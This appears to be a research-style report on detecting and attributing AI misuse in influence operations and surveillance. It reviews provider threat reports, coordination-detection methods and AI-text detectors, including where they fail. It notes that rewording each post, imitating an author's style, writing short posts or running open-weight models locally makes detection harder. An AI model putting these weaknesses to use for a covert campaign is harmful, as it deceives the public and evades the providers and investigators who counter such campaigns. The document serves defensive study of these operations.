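# Detecting and attributing the misuse of AI systems in surveillance, targeting and influence operations

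## What an attribution has to show and who can see the evidence

Attributing AI misuse means establishing which AI model produced a piece of content or did a piece of work, and which people or organisation used it. The question comes up mainly in influence operations, surveillance and military targeting. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, and its staff may use AI to write posts, articles and life stories for fake accounts. Police and intelligence services use AI to sift the data they have collected about people, and armed forces use it to help choose targets. These users seldom disclose what they do with AI, so the job of showing it falls to the companies that run the models, to social networks, and to journalists, researchers and officials who cannot see the records of either.

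Much of the AI in these cases is a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, translate, summarise and answer questions. People reach a model either through a chat window, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, or through an API (application programming interface), which makes it easier to produce text in volume because another program can send the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from Bangladesh in which one person's script called Claude repeatedly, each time asking for 15 headlines, three invented news stories in Bengali and 15 prompts for pictures.

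The first AI-generated content that investigators found in influence operations was fake portraits. On 20 December 2019 Facebook removed more than 900 pages, groups and accounts tied to an outlet called "The Beauty of Life", a network that Nimmo, Eib and colleagues analysed for the research company Graphika. Dozens of the accounts used portraits from a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, and Good Morning America's *Facebook's latest takedown has a twist* listed the flaws that gave them away: odd glasses, odd earrings and muddled backgrounds. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, found such faces in more than two-thirds of the influence operations it removed, according to OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022). OpenAI began publishing threat reports, which describe misuse that a company has found and stopped,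 in early 2024, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) marked two years of them. In May 2024 it described a first set of influence operations, none of which had relied on AI-generated content alone, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. The reports became regular in 2025, with OpenAI publishing in February, June and October and Anthropic in March, August and November. In 2026 OpenAI added shorter reports on one or two operations at a time, including *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered seven kinds of harm, including surveillance.

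### Four claims in one sentence

The statement "Russia used ChatGPT to attack an election" contains four claims: that somebody used AI, that the AI was a particular model or service, that the use was misuse, and that a particular operator or sponsor was responsible. The operator carries out an operation, and the sponsor orders or pays for it. Each claim can be true while the next is unproven.

A news site called the Lakeside Courier appears six weeks before a town votes on a lithium mine. One of its articles ends with a stray line offering to make the text shorter or more formal. Somebody evidently pasted the text from a chatbot, but many chatbots make such offers, so the line does not identify which one. An AI company then finds the article, word for word, in a customer's account, which shows which model was used. This is not yet evidence of misuse, since small publishers use chatbots every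 day to tidy their copy. The evidence of misuse comes when a reporter discovers that the Courier's five journalists do not exist, and the company finds that the same customer generated comments for sixty invented residents. The customer is still unidentified, having connected through a VPN, which hides a user's location, and paid with a prepaid card. Months later a leaked invoice leads to the operator, a marketing agency, but it is still unclear who hired the agency. The mining company would gain from a yes vote, but so would some landowners, and a motive does not show that any of them paid for the work.

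The claims are not a strict ladder, either. The five non-existent journalists would prove deception even if people had written every word.

Published cases fall short on each of these points, starting with the claim that somebody used AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. Users in Russia generated social media posts with ChatGPT to promote the institute's website, but the articles on the website did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Another text called a German government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Slavic word for traffic light, which suggests machine translation, itself a form of AI. A claim that AI was used therefore needs to specify which items it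 was used for and what it was used to do. The claim can also be false. Among the case studies in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the deception that reached the most people on social media was a hoax about the use of AI.

Identifying the model behind an operation is harder when the operation uses several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT and also asked it for image prompts to give to Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar case with video. Even correctly tracing an article to one model does not establish which model made the image published with it.

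Calling something misuse is a judgement about its purpose and context, and whoever makes that judgement should say whether they are applying the provider's rules, the law or some other standard. A case in OpenAI's February report shows how thin the evidence can be. The users of a small set of accounts, probably in China, asked ChatGPT for courteous English emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, and for help installing face-swapping software. OpenAI conceded that some of these requests looked like ordinary recruitment or legitimate software installation. It was suspicious because of the context, namely a sham consulting firm and an interest in geopolitics, but it could not establish whether anyone had sent the emails.

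Most cases leave open who was responsible. The person behind the Bangladeshi script rotated through 29 Claude accounts and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", which is very clear evidence of misuse. Every story favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, but Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes similar outcomes in OpenAI's October 2026 cases. Seven fake journalists had placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran, but OpenAI named no person or organisation behind them. For a Russian campaign in Latin America, OpenAI described evidence of connections to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania but did not attribute the campaign to it. Shared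 material does not settle the question either. When one X account posted images that a different Chinese-origin operation had used earlier, OpenAI judged the overlap too weak to establish that the two were connected.

### What each observer can see

The provider, the company that runs a model, can see accounts, prompts and answers, as well as when and where people connect from. OpenAI placed the sham consultants in mainland China, though their firm claimed to be in Hong Kong, partly because they wrote in simplified characters and kept mainland office hours. Users also reveal who they work for in what they type. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operatives drafted updates for their bosses in ChatGPT, which exposed campaigns that nobody had attributed to Russia. Three Iranian operators registered with Claude through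 VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation.

A provider first has to notice the activity, through its own detection tools or a tip, and even then it attributes only "where the evidence allows", in the words of Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page. Its records also don't show what happens to text outside the chat window. OpenAI found comments from one ChatGPT account posted word for word under various X and Telegram names, but could not confirm how they got there. What users write in prompts may also be untrue. A scammer entering the day's takings or an official reporting a success to superiors may be exaggerating, and OpenAI says repeatedly that it cannot verify such figures.

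The platform is the social network, messaging service or host on which an operation publishes or acts. It holds the registration details, the logins and the accounts it has already deleted. Facebook makes a small part of this information public. For example, a page called El Horizonte claimed an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook's page information listed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The platform cannot see the prompt given to an AI system, because a comment pasted in from ChatGPT arrives as text, like any other comment.

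Outside investigators have only public evidence and what sources give them. Public evidence can still reveal a lot. Many of the African articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's staff found no record of him in Norway's national research database or the university library, and matched a photo of him to the old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Outsiders could have made the same checks online. But public evidence can disappear within days. In another case, an operator recorded in its own report that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts that quickly.

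Surveillance leaves outsiders even less evidence, because the files it produces are not published. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that draws on data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The provider's logs showed this work, which could have gone on without appearing in any post or web page.

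The three views are most useful in combination. In August 2024 Microsoft published a set of web domains that it attributed to an Iranian operation, STORM-2035. OpenAI traced the domains to ChatGPT accounts and saw that the same people were also generating content for X and Instagram. It passed this on, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. Nobody had publicly linked that campaign to STORM-2035 before. OpenAI says it can help in such cases because operators come to a model after they have acquired email addresses and social media accounts, but before they publish.

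That middle position disappears when operators run the model themselves. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training. If they run it on their own machines, no company receives their prompts, and no provider has a log to search. If they rent the model from a hosting firm, that firm becomes the provider. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. Other reports from this user mentioned local teams trying out DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models. OpenAI found the campaign's unusual hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, and judged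 that the posts had not come from its own models. It could not confirm the claim about the Chinese models, which it knew of only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

This also skews the published record toward operators who used a hosted service and got caught. Threat reports mostly omit those who never used one.

### Error rates and the base rate

Without a log, an investigator has to infer from the text which model produced it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations. If the provider planted a signal in the text when generating it, a detector with the right key can check for it. Without such a signal, the investigator compares the text with reference material from candidate models, and the conclusion is generally only probable. Either test can accept a false match or miss a real one.

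Many such tests are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as "from the operation" and "not from the operation". In this example, the true positive rate is the share of items from the operation that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other items that it wrongly flags. Investigators most want to know how likely a flagged item is to be from the operation. Calculating that requires both rates and the base rate, which is the share of all the items examined that are from the operation.

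Suppose that a platform carries 1,000,000 posts on some subject and that 10,000 of them come from an operation, a base rate of 1%. A detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9,000 of the operation's posts and misses 1,000. It also flags 1% of the 990,000 other posts, which is 9,900. Of the 18,900 flags, fewer than half are right. In general, with *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

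share of flags that are right = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same detector looks excellent or useless depending on where somebody points it.

| Operation's posts per 1,000,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |

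The detector performs the same in every row. It is 90 times as likely to flag a post from an operation as it is to flag an innocent post, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 90. A test that is too weak for screening a whole network can therefore still be worth running on a few accounts that other evidence has already made suspect. In practice, nobody knows the base rate beforehand, so results should be given for a range of plausible base rates.

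A detector of AI-written text would also flag the many innocent people who write with AI. If the operation used AI to generate all 10,000 of its posts in the same million, and 5% of the other 990,000 posts were written with a chatbot's help, a perfect detector would flag 59,500 posts. Every flag would be correct about AI use, but about five in six would fall on people who have nothing to do with the operation.

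## Finding a coordinated operation in public data

One stranger's opinion carries little weight online, so an influence operation usually runs many accounts or websites. When the same few people run them all, the accounts tend to post the same links, repeat the same phrases and be active at the same hours. Outside investigators can search public posts for these patterns without knowing beforehand which accounts are suspect. They are looking for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts or sites that work together while posing as independent. Public data is much better evidence that accounts work together than that they are posing as independent.

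Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out a general method that later studies have built on in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that real users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. For example, a single account may change its name for a good reason, but a group of accounts swapping names in rotation is hard to explain by chance.

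### From posts to clusters

The investigator starts with a guess about how the operation works, because the guess determines what to collect. If a network seems to be promoting certain websites, the investigator compares the links that each account shares. Accounts in other operations may repeat the same hashtags, images or wording, or post at the same moments. The investigator then sets aside accounts with too little activity to judge. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, keep only accounts with at least ten relevant posts and ten different items (links, hashtags or reposted messages). They also drop any item that fewer than ten accounts used.

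A program then counts how often each account used each item, and gives rare items more weight. Silva and colleagues use

weight of an item = ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

where *N* is the number of accounts in the data and *n* is the number that used the item. Multiplying an account's counts by the weights gives a list of numbers for that account. The cosine similarity of two accounts *a* and *b* is then

similarity = Σ *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / (√Σ *a*ⱼ² × √Σ *b*ⱼ²)

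where *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are their weighted counts for item *j*. It is 0 if the accounts have no item in common and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose that 1,000 accounts are posting about the vote on the lithium mine, and compare three of them.

| Item | Accounts using it | Weight | Uses by A | Uses by B | Uses by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtag for the vote | 500 | 1.10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
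| Link to a Lakeside Courier article | 10 | 4.62 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Link to a local radio report | 50 | 3.04 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The weighted list for A is (5.49, 9.23, 0) and for B it is (1.10, 9.23, 0). Their similarity is (5.49 × 1.10 + 9.23 × 9.23) / (10.74 × 9.30), or 0.91. A and C score 0.34, and B and C score 0.08. Without the weights, A and C would have looked most alike, at 0.86 against 0.75 for A and B, because A and C both use a hashtag that half the town is using. In a real study, the activity filter would rightly exclude all three, since two shared links prove very little.

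In a large dataset, almost every account shares something with another, so investigators have to drop the weak links. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, kept only the strongest 0.001% of links. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) describes testing many cut-offs and judging each by how densely connected the remaining clusters are. No single cut-off is correct, because a looser one catches more of the operation but also more uninvolved accounts.

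The remaining network splits into clusters of accounts joined by strong links. Elmas and colleagues began with 4.5 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the war in 2023, and ended with 11 clusters of six or more accounts, 541 accounts in all. Every link strong enough to keep came from retweeting the same accounts or using the same words. Shared hashtags, web addresses and images produced none. Finally, a person reads what each cluster posted, a step Pacheco and colleagues recommend even though their method needs no labelled examples.

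A fixed cut-off can wrongly flag very active accounts, which look alike by chance. Silva and colleagues correct for this by simulation. Over 100,000 draws, they assign items to accounts at random, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity the same, and record how similar two accounts with given activity levels turn out to be. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random draws reached that value for the less active pair, but more than 90% did for the more active pair, so the second pair's similarity was no evidence of coordination.

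The evaluation covered nine operations that the platform had already identified, and mixed each operation's accounts with ordinary accounts that had posted on related topics at similar dates. The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen account from the operation ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The best version of the method averaged about 0.75, but it ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where ordinary users looked more coordinated than the operation did. About half of the operations' accounts never received a score, because they had too little activity to pass the filters. Finding no cluster is therefore only weak evidence that no operation exists.

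### Matching a message across wordings and languages

Comparing words misses copies of a message that somebody has translated or rewritten. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, has an open-source tool called *D3lta* for finding them. *Unmasking information manipulation*, a 2023 paper by VIGINUM staff (Richard, Giordani and colleagues), describes the method.

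D3lta strips out links and usernames, skips messages shorter than 30 letters, and compares the remaining messages in pairs. It starts with meaning. A model called the Universal Sentence Encoder, trained on 16 languages, turns each message into 512 numbers, and messages that mean similar things get similar numbers whatever language they are in. The distance in meaning is the angle between the two lists of numbers, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

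distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

If two messages are close in meaning but in different languages, D3lta labels them a translation. If they are in the same language, it counts the letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. It labels the pair a copy ("copy-pasta") if that count is at most 31% of the longer message's length, and a rewording if it is higher.

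To test D3lta, Richard and colleagues took 300 short texts: tweets about disasters, French book reviews and news headlines. They used ChatGPT to produce near-copies and rewordings, and the translation service DeepL to produce versions in ten languages. Of the resulting 12,000 pairs, 3,000 were unrelated texts. D3lta separated related from unrelated pairs with 99.2% precision (the share of its matches that were right) and 99.2% recall (the share of true matches that it found). It correctly classified more than 98% of translations and unrelated pairs, and more than 93% of copies and rewordings.

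Three quarters of the pairs in that test were true matches, a far higher share than on any social network. VIGINUM has also released a more realistic set, in which fewer than 1% of the pairs are related. When Richard and colleagues moved on to real tweets, they lowered the maximum distance in meaning for a match from 0.33 to 0.2 to avoid false matches.

The tweets came from a Venezuelan network that Twitter had taken down in 2021. D3lta found duplicated messages from 177 of 239 accounts, and these accounts fell into two main groups. One group, of 17 accounts, defended Alex Saab, a businessman with ties to the Venezuelan government, by copying messages and translating them from Spanish into English and Portuguese. Those accounts were created between 4 and 9 May 2021 and posted only during the same six hours of the day. The other group, of 152 accounts, promoted Mexican politicians, drinks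 and the television series *The Walking Dead*. An earlier investigation had found the same two groups by other means, which is good support for the method. But Twitter had already removed every account in the data, so this test cannot measure how often D3lta would link innocent people.

D3lta can also match a sentence with its negation. In VIGINUM's demonstration, it matches "cats are grey" with "cats are not grey", labelling the pair a copy when both sentences are in French and a translation when one is in English. A claim and its rebuttal can therefore end up in the same cluster, and someone has to read them to tell them apart.

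### Links between websites

Websites leave traces besides their text. Registering a domain name creates a dated record, each site runs on a server with an address, and a page's code often contains identifiers, such as an advertising account number. An investigator can add these to the network as items and apply the same rule about rarity. Millions of unrelated sites use the large hosting companies, so a shared host is weak evidence by itself. An identifier tied to a single customer's account is much stronger evidence. Innocent matches can still occur when a web designer has many clients or someone copies a page template without removing its identifiers.

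Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a network with several such links. On 11 September 2025, seemingly unconnected local news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The articles covered the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, and each version had a tone adjusted to its region. Newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency also publish the same story within minutes, so the timing was only a reason to look further.

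The network had about 70 sites. The operator registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and served all the sites from one shared deployment, whose identifier tied them to a single account. The sites' journalists were fictitious. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated portraits, posted comments. Most of the fake accounts were created in June and July 2025, when the domains were also being registered. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the content.

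Each of these facts has a possible innocent explanation. A publisher may well launch several sites in one summer on one server, but it is much harder to explain why it would also invent the reporters and readers.

The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew little visible response. It used Claude to rewrite the same source story in opposite political directions for different audiences, so a search for sites that share an opinion would have put its sites in separate groups. The prompts all specified the same layout, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Only Anthropic could see the prompts, but this uniformity may also show in the published pages. Anthropic released a sample of the domains along with the deployment identifier, which other investigators can use to look for more of the network.

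### When a language model writes every post

Near-identical articles exposed that network, but a language model can write a different version of a message for every account at almost no cost. To measure how much this hurts detection, an investigator needs to know for certain which accounts belong to the operation, which is almost never possible on real platforms. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) solved this problem by adding invented campaigns to a copy of real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran from March to August 2025. They then added groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the dataset, without posting anything on Telegram. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, wrote all the posts for these channels: ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional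 story. They generated each of 20 kinds of campaign three times and tested how well five detectors could pick out the invented channels.

| What the detector compares | AUC in favourable campaigns | AUC in harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy one text | 0.36–0.53 when each channel has its own wording |
| Shared links | 1.00 when posts carry the same link | No better than chance without one |
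| Moment of posting | 0.95–0.97 within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when spread over six hours |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 for rewordings of a story with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague stories |
| Similar meaning in any language | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day with vague stories |

The first three detectors each detect one habit and are useless against campaigns that lack it. Comparing meaning works far better, and it found campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as those in a single language. It is weaker on quiet campaigns, where the AUC is misleading. Even with an AUC of 0.94, only about one of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest version, ten channels each retold the story in their own voice once a day. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to catch eight of the ten, it also flagged 16.6% of the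 ordinary channels. These were about 32 channels, or four false alarms for every correct detection.

The rate of false alarms varied widely between groups of channels. The detector flagged 29% of channels that collect reports from open sources and 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli), so these rates are imprecise. The likely cause of the false alarms is that some ordinary channels relay the same few sources all day, which resembles a coordinated campaign.

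Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulation, in which the language model simulated the ordinary channels as well. Comparing meaning now gave an AUC of only about 0.6. This was partly because the simulated channels were so alike that their typical coordination score was about 40 times that of real ones, and partly because the campaign channels published more cover material in the simulation. The result still suggests that as more ordinary people write with AI, the similarity among a campaign's channels will stand out less. The detector also flagged several simulated channels as members of the campaign after they repeated its story, because similarity of content cannot distinguish the people running a campaign from the people it has persuaded.

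Rewording a post does not change when an account posts, or whether it starts discussions or joins them. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied this behaviour in 12,064 Reddit users, using data from 2015 to 2018. The users included 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts. For each user they estimated a behavioural policy, which is the probability, in a given situation, of each possible next action, such as starting a thread, commenting on one, replying to somebody or waiting. A classifier then sorted users by their policies alone.

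The score was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to the small group of Russian accounts and the large group of ordinary users. With full histories, the best policies scored 94.9% and a text-based classifier scored 91.2%. The gap was much wider when the classifiers were given only a user's first three actions: 91.4% against 74.2%. New Russian accounts tended to open several threads in quick succession, whereas new ordinary users mostly began by replying to others. The Russian accounts were also about twice as likely to act again within a minute (25.2% of the time against 12.8%) and more than three times as likely to wait over 72 hours. When Schneider and colleagues replaced 40% of the recorded actions with random ones, the most robust version still scored 90.9%.

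These results are strong, but they come from one operation that people ran before modern language models existed. The text compared was therefore written by humans, and the study can't show how an operation would score if a model also decided when to post and whom to answer. Of the 99 accounts, 18 behaved much more like ordinary users than the rest did. Russian accounts were also so rare in the data that a false positive rate of just 1% would flag more ordinary users than there were Russian accounts.

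### Telling activists and fans from operations

People who care about the same thing share links, repeat slogans and post at the same time, often because somebody has openly asked them to. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three separate properties. For example, activists can coordinate under their own names, and one person acting alone can deceive others with a fake account. Researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling whether it is authentic. Fans may also act together without a plan. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that viral trends and hashtags spontaneously synchronize the activity of users who share an identity.

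A search for coordination can find very different kinds of groups. Among the 11 clusters that Elmas and colleagues found, one promoted the press office and publications of the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim community, and another reposted a Pakistani religious organisation's greetings. A third pasted the same appeal for Starlink satellite internet in Gaza, where communications really had gone down. Elmas and colleagues examined the 191 posts that the groups had amplified most and found 12 misleading ones, all in three of the clusters. They may have missed some, since a language model sorted the posts first and a person checked only those it flagged.

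Angry language did not indicate which groups spread false claims. The most hostile cluster had none of the 12 misleading posts. Five were in a calm-sounding cluster that promoted an Indian fact-checking organisation. Those five posts falsely presented old footage of an Egyptian student protest as proof that Al Jazeera had staged scenes of dead bodies in Gaza.

To separate such groups from operations, analysts first need a fair comparison. Football fans will look coordinated next to the general public, so the right comparison is with other fans of the same club in the same week. The random draws of Silva and colleagues account for how active accounts are and how popular items are, but not for shared interests. Analysts then look for an organiser who has made the campaign public, and for signs that the participants are not who they seem to be. The Venezuelan network's accounts posted in waves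 lasting one or two hours, and the same cluster promoted beer and candidates for office, which few fan clubs do. Without those signs, its posts about *The Walking Dead* could have passed for enthusiasm.

Another of the 11 clusters consisted of accounts that had all posted the same sentence calling on American lawmakers to press for restraint. The sentence came from a public campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation, which advertised it on its website. The campaign could explain the identical posts, but the accounts had written almost nothing else and otherwise only retweeted. Elmas and colleagues suspected that a network of automated accounts had joined a genuine campaign, but they could not confirm this from public data.

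## Establishing that text was written by AI

Coordination analysis can show that several accounts are pushing the same message, but people working from a list of talking points could have written every post. The best public evidence that a language model wrote a text is left in by accident. People who publish a model's output without reading it sometimes include part of their own instructions, a refusal, or the model's comments on the task. The stray offer to shorten the article in the Lakeside Courier example was such a line. Human authors hardly ever type these lines except to quote them or make a joke, so a single one can be stronger evidence than a statistical test.

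### Prompts, refusals and comments left in the text

DCWeekly.org looked like a right-leaning Washington news outlet with 17 writers. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) concluded that none of the writers appeared to be genuine and linked the site to a Russian campaign. The site lent credibility to invented stories, such as one that the wife of Ukraine's president had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. It published them among thousands of ordinary news stories. For most of the two years before September 2023, the operators copied the ordinary stories word for word, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the source's name with DCWeekly's.

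On 20 September 2023, a new kind of story began to appear that matched nothing else online word for word. The stories were about 200 words long, with an introductory paragraph and a closing summary, and most used the same pictures as a Fox News story from the same day. Linvill and Warren suspected that a language model was rewriting Fox News, and lines left in the articles confirmed it. One read "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model." Others mentioned instructions to leave out the names of news networks or to be cynical about the American government. Three articles ended with a "Score Explanation" of why the story scored 75 for importance, so the operators were apparently also using AI to choose what to publish.

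Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than 1% of the stories contained such leftovers. The case that AI wrote the rest depends on their similarity to those stories in date, length, structure and use of borrowed pictures. Dozens of articles about the war between Israel and Hamas also contained irrelevant digs at "big corporations" and "pharma", which matched a leaked description of whom to portray badly. The line about GPT-3 is better evidence that AI was used than that the model was GPT-3, because language models can misstate their own names.

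Because the change happened on a known date, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could compare the site before and after it, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of topics. In an experiment with 880 Americans, articles from the AI period about the war in Ukraine were about as persuasive as earlier ones, and readers found the site equally credible. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else about the operation changed at the same time. Similar sites followed within months, in a network that researchers call CopyCop.

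Refusals exposed a different operation in 2023, a network of automated accounts on Twitter. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used at the time when declining a request. They found it in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people posting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. Several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that had posted the phrase and linked to at least one of those sites, and named this group "fox8". The accounts in it followed each other, used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

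The fox8 accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed the use of a model, and 81% of these were responses to requests for harmful content. A model's output rarely identifies it as AI when the model complies with a request, so leaked text is a biased sample of an operation's prompts, and the 81% figure does not show that most of the operator's requests were harmful. Only careless operators leave such text in their posts, so its absence is no evidence that people wrote them. An investigator who finds a leaked line should archive the page at once, as Linvill and Warren did, because the line is easy to delete.

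A leaked prompt also does not show that anyone is running an influence operation. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes an Australian media lawyer accused of using AI to plagiarise thousands of articles for a network of sites that carried advertising or otherwise made money. One article contained the prompt, which began by telling the model it was an experienced sports journalist.

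### How statistical detectors work

Most AI text contains no such mistake, so investigators have to rely on statistical differences between human and AI writing. These differences are by-products of how models write, unlike a watermark, which a provider adds on purpose.

One kind of detector is a supervised classifier, which is trained to tell human and AI text apart using examples whose origin is known. The commercial detector Pangram works this way. Its developers also search for human texts that it wrongly flags and retrain it on those to lower the false positive rate.

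Another kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. It runs the text through a reference model, which gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. The detector then averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

average log-likelihood = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the reference model gave to token *x*ᵢ. The result is always negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. AI text tends to score closer to zero because models favour likely words. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as the reference. Passages of 200 tokens averaged −3.46 if people had written them and −3.00 if a model had, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% per token against 5%. Individual passages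 varied by more than 0.4 around those averages, so many human passages looked more predictable than many AI ones.

Predictability also depends on the subject. If somebody asks a chatbot for an essay on an odd topic, the essay will be hard to predict for a reference model that has not seen the request. Binoculars, a detector that researchers often use for comparison, corrects for this with two similar models. It measures how unpredictable the text is to one model, then divides that by how unpredictable the other model's predictions for each next word are to the first. A low ratio suggests AI authorship, because the words are about as predictable as a model's own choices would have been at the same points.

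Each of these methods produces a score, and somebody has to set the threshold at which a text counts as AI-written. The usual way is to run the detector on human-written texts and choose a threshold that wrongly flags, say, 5% of them. That false positive rate holds only for texts similar to the ones used to set the threshold.

### Long passages and short posts

The best commercial detectors now do very well on long passages of polished English. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 pre-2022 passages of about 500 words by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), mostly fiction. Three recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the AI passages. When the models were given plain requests,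 no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of passages overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. That rate would produce nearly 6,000 false flags among the 990,000 innocent posts in the earlier base-rate example. The writers were also professionals, whose prose may be easier to recognise as human than that of the average person online.

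Older and free tools can be far worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared the same three companies' detectors with an open-source classifier, which misclassified up to 78% of human text. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The technology site The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates mostly stayed under 1% on short texts, while the other two commercial tools performed poorly on very short samples.

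Influence operations often publish very short texts. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025), for example, describes at least 400 X accounts that posted slightly different AI-generated versions of the same messages in support of figures in the second Trump administration. A detector that averages over tokens has few tokens to average in such posts. Janga and Zhan measured the effect of length using human text from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews, and AI text from two open-weight models. The middle columns of this table give the share of AI text caught when they set a separate threshold for each length, with a false positive rate of about 5%. The last column gives the false positive rate when they applied the threshold for 200-token passages to every length.

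| Tokens | AI text caught by log-likelihood | AI text caught by Binoculars | Binoculars' false positives with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% | 6.8% |

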